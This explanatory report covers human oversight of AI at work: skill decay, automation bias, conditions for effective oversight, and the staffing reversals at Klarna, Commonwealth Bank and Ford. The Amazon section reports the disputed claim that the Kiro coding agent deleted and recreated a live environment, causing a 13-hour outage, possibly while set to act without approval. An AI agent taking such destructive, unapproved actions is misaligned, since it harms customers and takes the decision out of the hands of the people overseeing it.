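# Staff Cuts, Skills Gaps and the Human Oversight of AI in Companies

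## What it takes to oversee and stop an AI system at work

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Companies that automate work usually rely on a few remaining employees to watch the software and step in when something goes wrong. The EU's AI Act requires such oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Whether employees can actually step in depends on how many of them remain after the automation, what they know, and how much of the work they still do themselves.

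A hypothetical wholesaler pays about 1,200 supplier invoices a day. Twelve clerks used to handle roughly a hundred each. The company then hands the process to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps with little human direction, using tools and changing files, accounts or settings. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order and schedules the payment. Nine clerks leave. The other three stay "in the loop", which in practice means they settle the cases the agent flags as doubtful and take over if it fails.

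Then several suppliers change the layout of their documents, and the agent starts to process credit notes (which record money the supplier owes the wholesaler) as invoices and pay them. Every payment has a matching document, so no alert appears, and the suppliers have little reason to call because they are receiving money.

### The four steps of an intervention

The three clerks now have to notice the fault, understand it, stop the agent and restore the work. A company can find one of these steps easy and have no way to do the next.

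People need time to look for an AI system's mistakes if they are to notice them. If it takes two minutes to check an invoice against its order, checking all 1,200 takes forty hours a day, and three clerks have twenty-four between them. So they check a sample, or only what the agent flags, and it doesn't flag the credit notes. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), twelve people with backgrounds in psychology and computer science faced a similar problem. They had 20 minutes to check the grades an AI model had given to 82 test answers, which is under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier working out where the model was weak and looking there, or concentrating on borderline cases. Some liked to pick the answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is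 understandable but doesn't protect against errors. These were small workshops about interface design, so they are better evidence of how the job feels than of how many errors people catch.

Understanding a problem takes skill in the work itself and current knowledge of the situation. A clerk who spots an odd payment has to know what a credit note is, how this supplier issues them, and what the agent has been doing this week. Her response depends on the cause. She can correct the one payment if the supplier sent a muddled document, but if the agent is misreading a whole class of documents, the harm grows for as long as it keeps running.

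To stop the agent, the clerk needs an account that can suspend it, and she must know whether suspending it also halts the payments already in the bank's queue. She also needs the authority to suspend it without first finding a manager. Suspending the agent will delay payments to other suppliers, and a clerk who expects to be blamed for that may well wait another hour to be sure.

Restoring the work takes the most people. Somebody has to find the wrong payments and get the money back while new invoices keep coming. With the agent off, three clerks at the old pace clear 300 invoices a day, and the backlog grows by 900 a day. The wholesaler therefore can't leave the agent off for a week, even though switching it off takes only a minute. Written instructions and rehearsals would help, but few companies seem to have them for AI. In the European results of the 2026 survey by ISACA, an association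 of IT professionals, 71% of organisations have run no exercises for AI-related incidents, and 3% have mature, formal runbooks (step-by-step instructions) for them (*Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink*). The scenarios ISACA lists are mostly data leaks and AI-assisted fraud, so the figures are only loosely relevant to an agent that pays the wrong bills.

### Conditions for effective oversight

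Researchers have worked out similar requirements more formally. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask when a person is able to do that. They propose four conditions, and they hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets all of them:

- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
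- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and to choose an action against it.
- Self-control: she can decide on that action and follow it through.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

Epistemic access lets a person notice and understand problems, and causal power lets them stop the system. A broken stop button gives no causal power, and neither does a review screen whose corrections the system ignores by default. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options" and distinguish them from real but unattractive options, such as halting a whole production line. In a company, the difference can be small in practice. If an employee has to file a report when she overrides the system but not when she accepts its output, she may let a wrong output pass because she doubts that she could justify the override.

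An overseer's self-control depends largely on how the job is designed. Sterz and colleagues describe a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. She fails the self-control condition through no fault of her own. An overseer's intentions can also go wrong for ordinary reasons. An HR manager's duties to invite the best candidates and to guard against unfair rankings sometimes conflict, and she may favor the hiring target because that is the one her boss sees.

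According to the same paper, a person is morally responsible for an outcome exactly when she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. So a clerk who could not have known about the credit notes is not responsible for the loss, whatever her job description says. Employers may see it differently. ISC2 (2026), a membership organisation for cybersecurity staff, surveyed 856 of them who use AI at work. About 89% reported AI recommendations at their organisation that led to incorrect outcomes, though how often is unclear. Half said that the organisation then holds the human decision-maker ultimately accountable, and a further 8% said that nobody clearly owned the problem.

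*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns the conditions into a process of monitoring and intervening. Monitoring succeeds if the relevant signs are available and the overseers detect and interpret them correctly. In the credit note case, monitoring fails at the first step because the clerks' screens show nothing unusual. Intervention succeeds if the overseers are able to act, which includes having permission, skill and willingness, and if the action is feasible at that moment, given its cost and the time available. The paper also spreads oversight over several levels. A clerk corrects a single payment, while a developer who watches results over weeks retrains the system. This division is sensible, but it adds handovers between people. When Gaube and colleagues applied their scheme to a hiring process, they found a risk that two appointed overseers would each leave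 the problem to the other.

Both papers are conceptual. Gaube and colleagues tried their scheme on four fields, including air traffic control and medical diagnosis, which showed that people can fill in the template but not that doing so prevents harm. Restoring the work also gets too little attention. The closest idea is Gaube and colleagues' "handover", in which people take over from a failed system. They rank it as the least demanding form of effective oversight, below spotting errors and below performing better than either human or machine alone. This seems right for a single decision, since a radiologist can read one scan without the software. But handover may be the most difficult form when a process that used to employ twelve people now employs three.

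### Labour shortage, skills gap, skill decay and unformed skill

When a company can't step in, people tend to blame a lack of skilled staff. That lack can mean four things, which call for different remedies.

A labour shortage exists when too few people with a given skill are available to hire at the pay offered, as when the wholesaler advertises for experienced clerks and nobody suitable applies. A skills gap is the difference between what a job requires and what the staff in it can do. The three remaining clerks, for example, know invoices well but have never learned to read the agent's logs. Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. After two years of approving the agent's work, a clerk who used to untangle a disputed account in ten minutes needs an hour. An unformed skill is one that a person never acquired. A clerk who joined after the automation has not processed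 invoices by hand, which is how her older colleagues learned. Higher pay can fix a labour shortage and a course can close a skills gap, but decay calls for regular practice, and an unformed skill calls for a way of learning the job that is no longer part of the daily work.

Cybersecurity shows how hard it is to tell a labour shortage from a skills gap. ISC2 used to publish a yearly estimate of the worldwide "workforce gap", which Security Management's *Mind the Gaps* reported as 4.8 million people, against 5.5 million working in the field. ISC2 compared the number of staff respondents said their organisations needed for proper security with the number at work, rather than counting vacancies, so the estimate included posts that no employer had offered to pay for.

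ISC2's latest annual workforce study, *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), no longer includes the estimate. ISC2 explains that respondents had for two years ranked the need for critical skills above the need for more people. The study surveyed 16,029 practitioners and decision-makers online in May and June 2025, across North America, Latin America, Asia-Pacific, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It found that 34% thought their security team had the right number of staff, up from 30% the year before. But 59% reported critical or significant skills needs, up from 44%, and AI was the most common missing skill, at 41%. A quarter said that their organisation had put underqualified or inexperienced people into roles to cover skills gaps.

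Some 30% of respondents explained these gaps by saying their organisation couldn't find people with the needed skills, and 10% said it could find them but not afford them. Both fit the definition of a labour shortage. But 29% said there was no budget to hire enough people, which is a decision about spending. In the same survey, 24% reported layoffs in cybersecurity over the past year, rising to 32% in organisations with at least 10,000 staff. Employers cause some of what they call a shortage, but the survey doesn't show how much, since the people laid off may not have had the missing skills.

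ISC2 benefits from a finding that skills are a bigger problem than headcount, because it sells certifications, including the widely held CISSP. Its CEO told Infosecurity Magazine (*ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*, 2026) that it is working on a new one for AI security. SANS, a training company with the same interest, got a similar result in 2026 from almost 1,000 respondents, of whom 60% called skills gaps the greater problem and 40% staff numbers. Respondents in both surveys were judging their own teams, and neither organisation tested anyone's skills.

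Job advertisements provide evidence from outside the training business. Help Net Security's *The cyber talent shortage?* (2026) reports that the staffing firm CyberSN counted 235,786 US cybersecurity postings from January to September 2026, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025, an unusually strong year, and about 4% fewer than in 2024. If employers were desperate for people, postings should not be falling like this, although they measure advertised jobs and not hires. Since 2023, the share of postings for people who run and monitor security controls has fallen from 47.1% to 41.5%, while the share for governance, risk and compliance has grown from 9.4% to 14.8%, much of it for lawyers. Employers appear to want relatively more people to document risk and relatively fewer to notice and stop attacks.

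### Why automation wears away the skill it depends on

Surveys like these show which skills staff lack today. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and their control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation itself removes skills.

In her account, designers automate the parts of a job that they can specify in advance, which are mostly the routine parts. They leave the operator with the rest, along with the duty to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But the routine work was also the operator's practice. Manual skill deteriorates without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge also fades without use, because people recall quickly what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.

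Automation leaves people the hard cases. When it fails, something unusual has happened, and operators need more skill than they did before automation. But they have less, because watching the machine doesn't keep them in practice. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. She also saw that the loss of skill could stay hidden for a generation, because the first people to monitor an automated plant had run it by hand, and the plant relied on skill that their successors would never have the chance to acquire. She concluded that the most successful automation, where people rarely need to step in, may require the greatest investment in their training.

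Gaube and colleagues see the same dilemma in AI, where using a system may undermine the expertise that people need to oversee it. How far this applies to a job depends on whether the machine takes away the work that kept people skilled, as Bainbridge assumed from process control. It doesn't always do so. In the ISC2 survey of security staff who use AI, 35% said they spend less time on hands-on work than a year earlier, 32% said more, and 33% saw no change. If the agent takes the form-filling and the clerks spend the time they gain on disputed accounts, they may get better at the hard cases. If the company uses the saving to cut nine of the twelve clerks, the remaining three probably won't improve. The effect on newcomers is just as unclear. Of the same respondents, 56% said AI has reduced the need for entry-level roles and 53% said it is creating new ones.

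Even people who keep their skills can fail to use them. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output, or its lack of warnings, when it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues adopt an older definition, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A clerk shows this bias if she approves a payment without opening the document because the agent has marked it as matched. She makes the same mistake if she assumes that the day is going well because the agent has flagged nothing. The bias grows with the quality of the system. When the agent has been right for months, it is reasonable for her to spend her attention elsewhere, and since nothing bad follows, she does so more and more, which psychologists call "learned carelessness". Training that includes deliberate errors can help people spot errors later, though results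 on such remedies are inconsistent.

The out-of-the-loop problem appears after somebody has noticed the fault. People who have been supervising an automated process are slow or clumsy when they take it over, because they have lost practice and don't know what state the process is in. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris demonstrated this in 1995 in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Their participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules to give advice. The researchers varied how much of the decision the system took over, and then the system failed. Participants who had kept more control beforehand understood the situation better, and those who understood it less well took longer to decide on their own. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working through information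 to passively receiving it. This loss of understanding is separate from skill decay and can set in within one session.

For the wholesaler, this means that a clerk who has kept all her old ability may still struggle to take over when she suspends the agent. She doesn't know which suppliers have been promised early payment or which invoices are in dispute, as the twelve clerks did because they handled the paperwork. One remedy is to have the remaining staff process some invoices by hand every week, which reduces the saving that justified the agent.

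The four steps give the questions to ask about each case that follows, from Klarna's customer service to the training of airline pilots: who noticed the fault, who understood it, who could stop the system, and who was left to do the work.

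## Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Ford: relying on AI, then hiring people back

Klarna, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Ford have all publicly admitted that they relied too much on AI and needed more people. Only the bank's case comes close to the account newspapers often give of all three, in which a company replaces its staff with software, the software fails, and the staff come back. Klarna shrank mostly by not replacing people who left, and Ford lost its experienced engineers for reasons that seem to have had little to do with AI.

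### Klarna

Klarna is a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's models had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, and that cases took under two minutes, down from eleven.

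In November 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, raised the claim to the work of more than 850 full-time employees and $60 million in savings, according to Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025). Klarna made these estimates itself by converting chats into workers, and they depend on how many chats a person would have handled and how difficult those chats were. If the assistant mostly takes the simple questions, the questions left for people will take longer than the old average.

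Klarna's headcount fell over the same years, but the AI assistant explains less of the drop than it seems to. Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* gives 5,527 employees in 2022 and about 2,907 by 2025, a reduction made through attrition (people leaving of their own accord) and a hiring freeze. *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (Munis, 2026) gives a larger fall, from more than 7,000 in 2022 to less than 3,000. Klarna laid off about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out, which may account for part of the difference. Most of the agents who answered Klarna's customers worked for outside contractors and were never in its headcount, so the assistant could have replaced hundreds of them without changing that figure.

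Siemiatkowski expects Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% of staff leave each year. If Klarna replaced none of them, it would drop below 2,000 within two years, so the plan leaves room for some hiring. Attrition is kinder than redundancy, but the company has less control over who leaves. Employees stay for five years on average, so before long few will remember how a process worked before Klarna automated it.

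In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost when organising customer service, and that quality had suffered. He said customers should always be able to reach a person. Klarna began recruiting human agents again for remote work with flexible hours, in a pilot that started with two people.

That is a small reversal, and Klarna's accounts don't suggest that a large one followed. In the third quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) reported revenue of $1,009 million, up 12% on a year earlier, and 7% more active customers. Its net loss narrowed from $95 million to $65 million. Spending on customer service and operations rose only from $53 million to $54 million. Some of the cost of serving customers may be recorded elsewhere in the accounts, but this spending would probably have risen more if Klarna were rebuilding a large human service team.

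Noticing the problem was the weak step of the four at Klarna. A customer who gives up on a chatbot can look much like one whose problem it solved, since both conversations end quickly. Siemiatkowski admitted a general loss of quality, without naming any specific failure, more than a year after the first triumphant figures. Restoring the work was easier because people had kept answering about a third of the chats, so Klarna still had agents who knew the job and contractors who could supply more.

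### Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, had moved much faster. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 roles in the team that answers customers' calls. It said its voice bot, software that talks to callers and tries to settle their questions, had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week.

The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank staff, disagreed. It said calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and sending team leaders to answer phones. Employees could see this, and a manager who moves team leaders onto the phones knows that the team is short of people. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

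On 21 August the bank reversed its decision, saying that it had not properly considered all the relevant factors and that the 45 roles were not redundant. It apologised to the staff and let them choose between keeping their jobs, moving to another role in the bank and leaving.

Both sides' claims about call volumes could be partly true. A bot that settles 2,000 simple calls a week reduces the number that reach a person, but staff still have more to do if total demand grows by 3,000. The bank's admission was about its staffing decision, so outsiders can't judge from it how well the bot worked. The union had an interest in the worst reading of the figures, but the bank probably wouldn't have reversed the cut within a month if its own numbers had held up.

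Commonwealth Bank had weakened its ability to have staff take the work back. A voice bot needs people to take the calls it can't handle, and all calls if it breaks down, but the bank had decided how many to keep based on a few weeks' experience. It was also slow to notice that the phones were busy. The staff about to lose their jobs knew this, but it took a union and a tribunal to bring it to the decision-makers' attention.

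The mistake did the bank little harm because it came to light within weeks, while the 45 workers still had their skills and most could simply carry on. If the union had taken a year to expose it, the bank would have been training new staff. Employers without a union, or in countries where they don't have to justify redundancies, may take longer to discover such a mistake.

### Ford

Ford's mistake took years to become apparent. In June 2026 Charles Poon, its vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters that the company had wrongly assumed it could feed its design requirements into AI and get a high-quality product. Many of its most experienced engineers had retired or left before their knowledge got into the AI systems, as Moore reports in *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality* (2026). Design requirements contain only what someone thought to write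 down, while an engineer who has worked on several models from design to sale also knows which parts meet every requirement and still fail.

Ford uses AI for quality in at least two places, and Poon's admission fits the assembly line less well than the other. On the line, a system built from smartphones checks details such as hose and electrical connections and alerts the operator, who corrects any fault before the part moves on. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*, Ford runs more than 1,000 of these cameras in 33 plants and has kept them. The cameras can detect a loose hose but not a badly designed one, and Ford had fewer people left who could recognise a bad design.

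Why those people left is less clear. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) reports that Poon was vague about the reason and that Ford has shed about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020. Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) describes a 2019 restructuring that removed 7,000 jobs, which Ford presented as a way to become less bureaucratic. AI did not take engineers' jobs in either case. Ford lost expertise for ordinary corporate reasons and then expected AI to make up for it.

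"Rehired" also only partly describes what Ford did over the next three years. Ford (2026) announced that it had hired roughly 300 veteran engineers. Elsewhere it has given a figure of about 350 technical specialists, and in a later statement, printed in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, it said it had added them "through internal promotions or new talent". NDTV Profit's *AI Couldn't Replace Experience*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes many of them as former Ford employees and others as coming from suppliers. Ford seems not to have published a breakdown, so nobody outside the company can say how many of the 350 had worked there before.

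They look for problems before production starts. Ford freed them from daily production schedules, and they run compulsory design reviews every week. Carscoops reports that the specialist Samuel Matt and his team found during early testing of a new version of the Explorer that part of the manual tailgate closure didn't work. The specialists also train younger engineers and improve the data that Ford's AI tools learn from.

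Ford had mainly lost the ability to understand faults, and with it the ability to notice them early. Being able to stop the AI mattered less, because a design tool that misses a weak part raises no alarm, and the part goes into production. Ford learned of the problem from its costs. In 2023, hundreds of defects in the redesigned Super Duty truck forced it to slow production and inspect finished vehicles by hand, and Carscoops puts the loss at $1 billion. By mid-2024, according to Rogelberg, recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year, and customers and dealers were in effect doing the inspections.

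Ford presents its recovery as proof that bringing in the specialists worked. It cites the 2026 Initial Quality Study by the market research company JD Power (2026), which counts problems in the first 90 days of ownership. The study is based on responses from 78,514 people who had bought or leased a new car, together with dealers' repair records. IBTimes UK's *Ford Says 350 Veterans Helped Reduce New-Car Problems by 21%* (2026) reports that Ford had 152 problems per 100 vehicles, down from 193 the year before and the best result of any mass-market brand.

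The improvement is real, but the ranking can't show what caused it. The whole industry went from 192 problems to 175, its best year since 1997, so 17 of Ford's 41 points match the general trend. Around the same time, Ford also replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing, put those departments under one head in 2023, involved suppliers earlier, and set up a software quality team of 40 people. Ford says its biggest gain was in infotainment, the screens and phone connections in the dashboard, where the automated software tests are at least as likely an explanation as veteran hardware engineers. Ford had also been adding specialists for about two years when it scored 193, almost exactly the industry average. Their work may take that long to reach the cars on sale, but the same delay could apply to the new managers' work.

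The JD Power result also covers only 90 days, a short time in the life of a car. Ford issued a record 153 recalls in 2025, and by late June 2026 it had issued 51 more, covering over 11 million vehicles, more than double the next manufacturer. Kumar Galhotra, its chief operating officer, calls recalls a lagging indicator because they mostly concern older cars. Ford had also doubled the team that finds and fixes safety problems, according to The Detroit News, and a bigger team will find more. Both explanations are plausible, and under either one recalls should fall in the next few years. If they don't, the JD Power result will look less impressive.

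Ford hasn't turned against AI. Rosenholtz suspects that the veterans are only there to train their replacements, and chief executive Jim Farley has said that AI will replace half of all white-collar workers in the US. But if Ford stores what the veterans know in its systems and then lets them go, it will have the same problem again as soon as a new kind of part fails in a new way. The mentoring probably matters more in the long run than the stored knowledge, because it gives younger engineers a skill they might otherwise never develop.

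### How often companies reverse course

Relying on AI and then hiring people back has been nicknamed the "AI boomerang". In an Associated Press report on the Utah news site KSL, Lucy Beaumont of SHL, a British company that sells recruitment tests, said it is "happening in real time". According to the same report, nobody knows how common it is. Figures range from about one in twenty to more than half, largely because they measure different things.

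The highest figure comes from Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software. In early 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives. Of these, 39% said they had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI, and 55% of that group admitted to wrong decisions about the redundancies. That is about 21% of the companies in the survey, though news stories often shorten the finding to "55% of companies regret AI layoffs". A wrong decision also doesn't necessarily lead to rehiring. An executive might think she cut the wrong department, or cut too late, and never bring anyone back.

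Robert Half, a staffing firm, surveyed hiring managers in fields such as finance, marketing, law and health. Some said their company had cut positions primarily because of AI or automation and then hired again for the same or similar roles. The most common reasons were that the technology needed more human oversight than expected and that it couldn't replicate institutional knowledge (what employees know about how their organisation works). These reasons closely match what happened at Ford. But the question was about positions, so companies may have filled them with new people, perhaps on lower pay, who won't have their predecessors' institutional knowledge.

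Visier, which sells software for analysing staff data, reported in late 2025 on records covering 2.4 million employees at 142 companies. It found that 5.3% of laid-off employees later returned to the same employer, a rate that had been fairly stable since 2018, with a small recent rise. This is the firmest of the figures because it is based on what companies did, not on what managers remember or are willing to admit. But it covers layoffs for any reason, most of them unrelated to AI, and leaves out jobs that companies refilled with someone else.

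Suppose a company dismisses 100 support agents to make way for a chatbot, then a year later takes back five of them and hires 40 new people for similar work. Visier would accurately record a return rate of 5%. With equal accuracy, a hiring manager answering Robert Half would say that the company had cut jobs and restored them, and an executive answering Orgvue might well admit a mistake.

Klarna, Ford and Commonwealth Bank are all famous examples of the boomerang, but whether they count depends on the definition, and Visier's method would probably count none of them. Klarna laid nobody off to replace them with its assistant, and the agents it lost worked for contractors. Ford's returning engineers had mostly retired or left, as far as anyone can tell, and the engineers it promoted had never left. Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision to cut 45 jobs before most of those workers would have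 left the payroll.

Gartner, which advises companies on technology, surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue that were testing or using AI agents and similar automation. About 80% had reduced their workforce, and the rate was nearly the same whether the technology was paying off well or poorly. This finding doesn't measure rehiring, but it suggests that cutting staff is no sign that the automation works. In a separate forecast for customer service, Gartner expects half of the companies that cut staff because of AI to rehire by 2027, often under different job titles. That forecast is the analysts' judgement, and it will be hard to check because counts like Visier's miss rehires under new titles.

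Most of these organisations benefit from the answers they publish. A staffing firm earns money when companies hire again, and a seller of planning software earns money when executives fear they planned badly. SHL sells tests that employers use to choose whom to hire. These interests don't make the results false, but they influence which questions get asked and which answers go into the press release. However, counting only public cases would give too low a number, because, as Beaumont points out, a company whose shareholders applauded the cuts has little reason to announce that it is undoing them.

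I couldn't defend a precise estimate from this evidence. Companies rarely seem to rehire the people they dismissed, but they may fairly often refill similar jobs without announcing it.

### Cuts that lasted, and cuts that AI didn't cause

Many companies have cut jobs and not reversed the cuts. In September 2025 Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said that it had reduced its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents now handled much of the work. Salesforce sells such agents, so it has a reason to advertise the result and a strong reason not to reverse it. Even so, the example shows that a large cut can last beyond the first few months. Klarna is arguably another example, since it kept shrinking after admitting that it had gone too far. In Orgvue's survey, 45% of the executives who had made people redundant did not admit to any wrong decision.

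A staff cut that lasts may still have weakened oversight. The wholesaler with three clerks would count as a success in all of these surveys until its AI agent started to pay credit notes. Other companies may have judged correctly which work they could do without, and reporters would not cover them.

It is also doubtful that AI caused many of the layoffs. Employers cited AI for about 55,000 of the roughly 1.2 million US job cuts counted in 2025 by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. That is under 5%, though companies have cited AI more often since. Even that share may be too high. In January 2026 the consultancy Oxford Economics argued that some firms were presenting ordinary layoffs as AI layoffs because investors would rather hear about new technology than about weak demand or past overhiring. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output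 per remaining worker should be rising faster, and Oxford Economics saw little sign of that. In an August 2025 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, only about 1% of service firms in its region said they had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months.

Even a company's own explanation for job cuts can be hard to classify. Some employers in the Associated Press report cut jobs to free up money to invest in AI, which is different from AI doing the work. Amazon's chief executive attributed its October 2025 cuts to culture and said they were not really driven by AI, at least for now.

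Layoffs are a poor measure of how many jobs AI replaces. Klarna reduced its staff mostly through attrition and also ended contractors' work, and a count of layoffs would include neither. Other firms may be hiring fewer beginners. The sceptics are probably right that AI caused only a small share of the layoffs up to 2025, but they would be wrong to conclude that it removed only as many jobs as employers admitted.

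For the people who oversee the AI systems, the real reason for job cuts matters less than whether the work also disappeared. When a company cuts staff for some other reason and credits AI, the work is still there, and the remaining staff have to do it while also overseeing a system that could never replace their colleagues.

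## Amazon's outages, AI coding tools and job cuts

Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, while it was pressing its engineers to write software with AI. Several of its services failed over the same winter, and an engineer had been working with an AI tool in at least two of the incidents. Many news reports linked these events, saying that Amazon had dismissed people who understood its systems, let AI change those systems, and then had to make its senior engineers check the results. Amazon has disputed most of this account in two blog posts.

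### What happened between October 2025 and March 2026

Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon cut roughly 14,000 jobs in October, mostly among middle managers, and another 16,000 in January. The company had already cut more than 27,000 jobs between 2022 and 2023. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that efficiency gains from AI would let the company manage with fewer people. He later attributed the October cuts to culture, but a company memo about them mentioned the need to adapt to "transformative technology".

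In mid-December, between the two rounds, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, had an outage in one of its two mainland Chinese regions. A region is a group of data centres in one part of the world. The outage took down AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on cloud computing. Engineers had been using Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent. Few people outside the company knew of this until the Financial Times reported it in February 2026. Amazon replied with a blog post, which *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates to around 20 February.

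Amazon's retail website and shopping app failed for nearly six hours on Thursday 5 March, and customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. More than 22,000 users reported problems to the outage tracker Downdetector, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Amazon attributed the failure to "a software code deployment", meaning the release of a new version of a program. The Financial Times counted four high-severity incidents on the retail site within a week.

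On 10 March the retail technology teams held their weekly operations meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, had written to staff that the site's availability "has not been good recently". Attendance was normally optional, but he made it compulsory, Techzine reports. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that one faulty change did widespread damage, and linked it to "Gen-AI assisted changes". The note listed "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" among the contributing factors. Amazon published its second rebuttal the day after the meeting.

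| Point in dispute | Financial Times and CNBC | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the December interruption | Four insiders said that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption | User error: someone had misconfigured a role, which could happen with any tool or by hand |
| A second AWS event involving AI | Several employees said there had been one | "Entirely false" |
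| Cause of the March outages | An internal document named AI-assisted changes as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025 | Separate, unrelated problems, only one of which involved an AI tool |
| AI-written code | Early reports suggested that it had caused several outages | None of the incidents involved any |
| Senior sign-off | Junior and mid-level engineers now need it for AI-assisted changes | There is no new approval requirement |

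### What each side can and cannot show

The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than their tone suggests. An AWS role is a set of permissions under which a person or program can act. If this role allowed its holder to delete a live environment, a person using it could have done the same damage, as Amazon argues. But a person or program still had to choose to delete it, and Amazon's post leaves out what Kiro did. According to *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, AWS told CRN that Kiro by default requests authorisation before taking any action. So if the Financial Times is right about the deletion, either an engineer approved it, perhaps after approving many harmless requests, or someone had set Kiro not to ask.

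If an engineer approved the deletion, that person could have stopped it, but if Kiro was set to act without approval, nobody had that chance before the deletion ran. According to GeekWire, a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Consistent with this account, Amazon made peer review compulsory for production access (permission to change the live systems that customers use).

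The dispute over a second event is mostly about where it happened. The Financial Times had reported that Amazon acknowledged a second incident but said it did not affect a "customer-facing AWS service". After GeekWire published its article, an AWS spokesperson said the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon's phrase "entirely false" therefore applies to the claim that the event hit AWS, and Amazon doesn't deny that something went wrong.

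The distinction between AI-written code and AI-assisted changes matters more for the March outages. An engineer who follows an AI tool's advice makes an AI-assisted change even if she types every line herself. Amazon says that in the one incident involving AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon can therefore truthfully deny that AI-written code caused the outages, and the briefing note's reference to AI-assisted changes may also be accurate.

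Amazon also says in the same post that the cause of this incident was unrelated to AI, because its systems had let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. Engineers often look for causes this way, since they can add a missing safeguard but can't eliminate human error. But most people would say the bad advice was a cause too. The outdated wiki resembles Ford's trouble with its design requirements, because a colleague who knew the system might have known that nobody had updated the page.

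The two accounts also cover different periods. Amazon reviewed a few outages from a single week and found AI in one. According to Roytburg, the document that the Financial Times saw described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, and someone deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting. Nobody outside Amazon can tell from two versions of a document whether the deletion was meant to hide an embarrassing finding or correct a mistake. Amazon also hasn't said whether the AI-related incident was the six-hour outage, though several commentators have written as if it were.

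The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported senior sign-off as a new rule, as did Techzine. Amazon denied this and says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims. Wharton's later analysis, *Governing AI Agents*, still lists extra senior reviews among Amazon's responses. The documents reported by CNBC are less specific. They show that Treadwell announced temporary practices to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail site. The HR Digest quotes him as also promising longer-term safeguards, both "deterministic and agentic", meaning fixed automatic rules and AI agents that check changes.

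Most likely, Treadwell's teams planned extra approvals for some critical systems and reporters mistook this for a general rule. Alternatively, Amazon may have dropped a broader plan after the press learned of it. Both sides agree that Amazon tightened its checks after each episode.

Both sides also have reasons to slant their accounts. Amazon sells Kiro and its other coding tools to AWS customers, so a story about its agent deleting a live environment is bad for business. The Financial Times relied partly on anonymous employees, at a time when Amazon was dismissing thousands of their colleagues. The log of Kiro's actions, the permissions on the role and Amazon's incident reviews could show which account is right, but they are all internal.

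### Did the job cuts make the outages worse?

Several engineers told the Financial Times that the layoffs left them with more daily "Sev2s", incidents that need a quick response to prevent an outage. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* quotes a long-serving employee who called the daily work "untenable" and said problems were piling up while executives pointed to "some bigger AI picture". Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the increase in disruptions.

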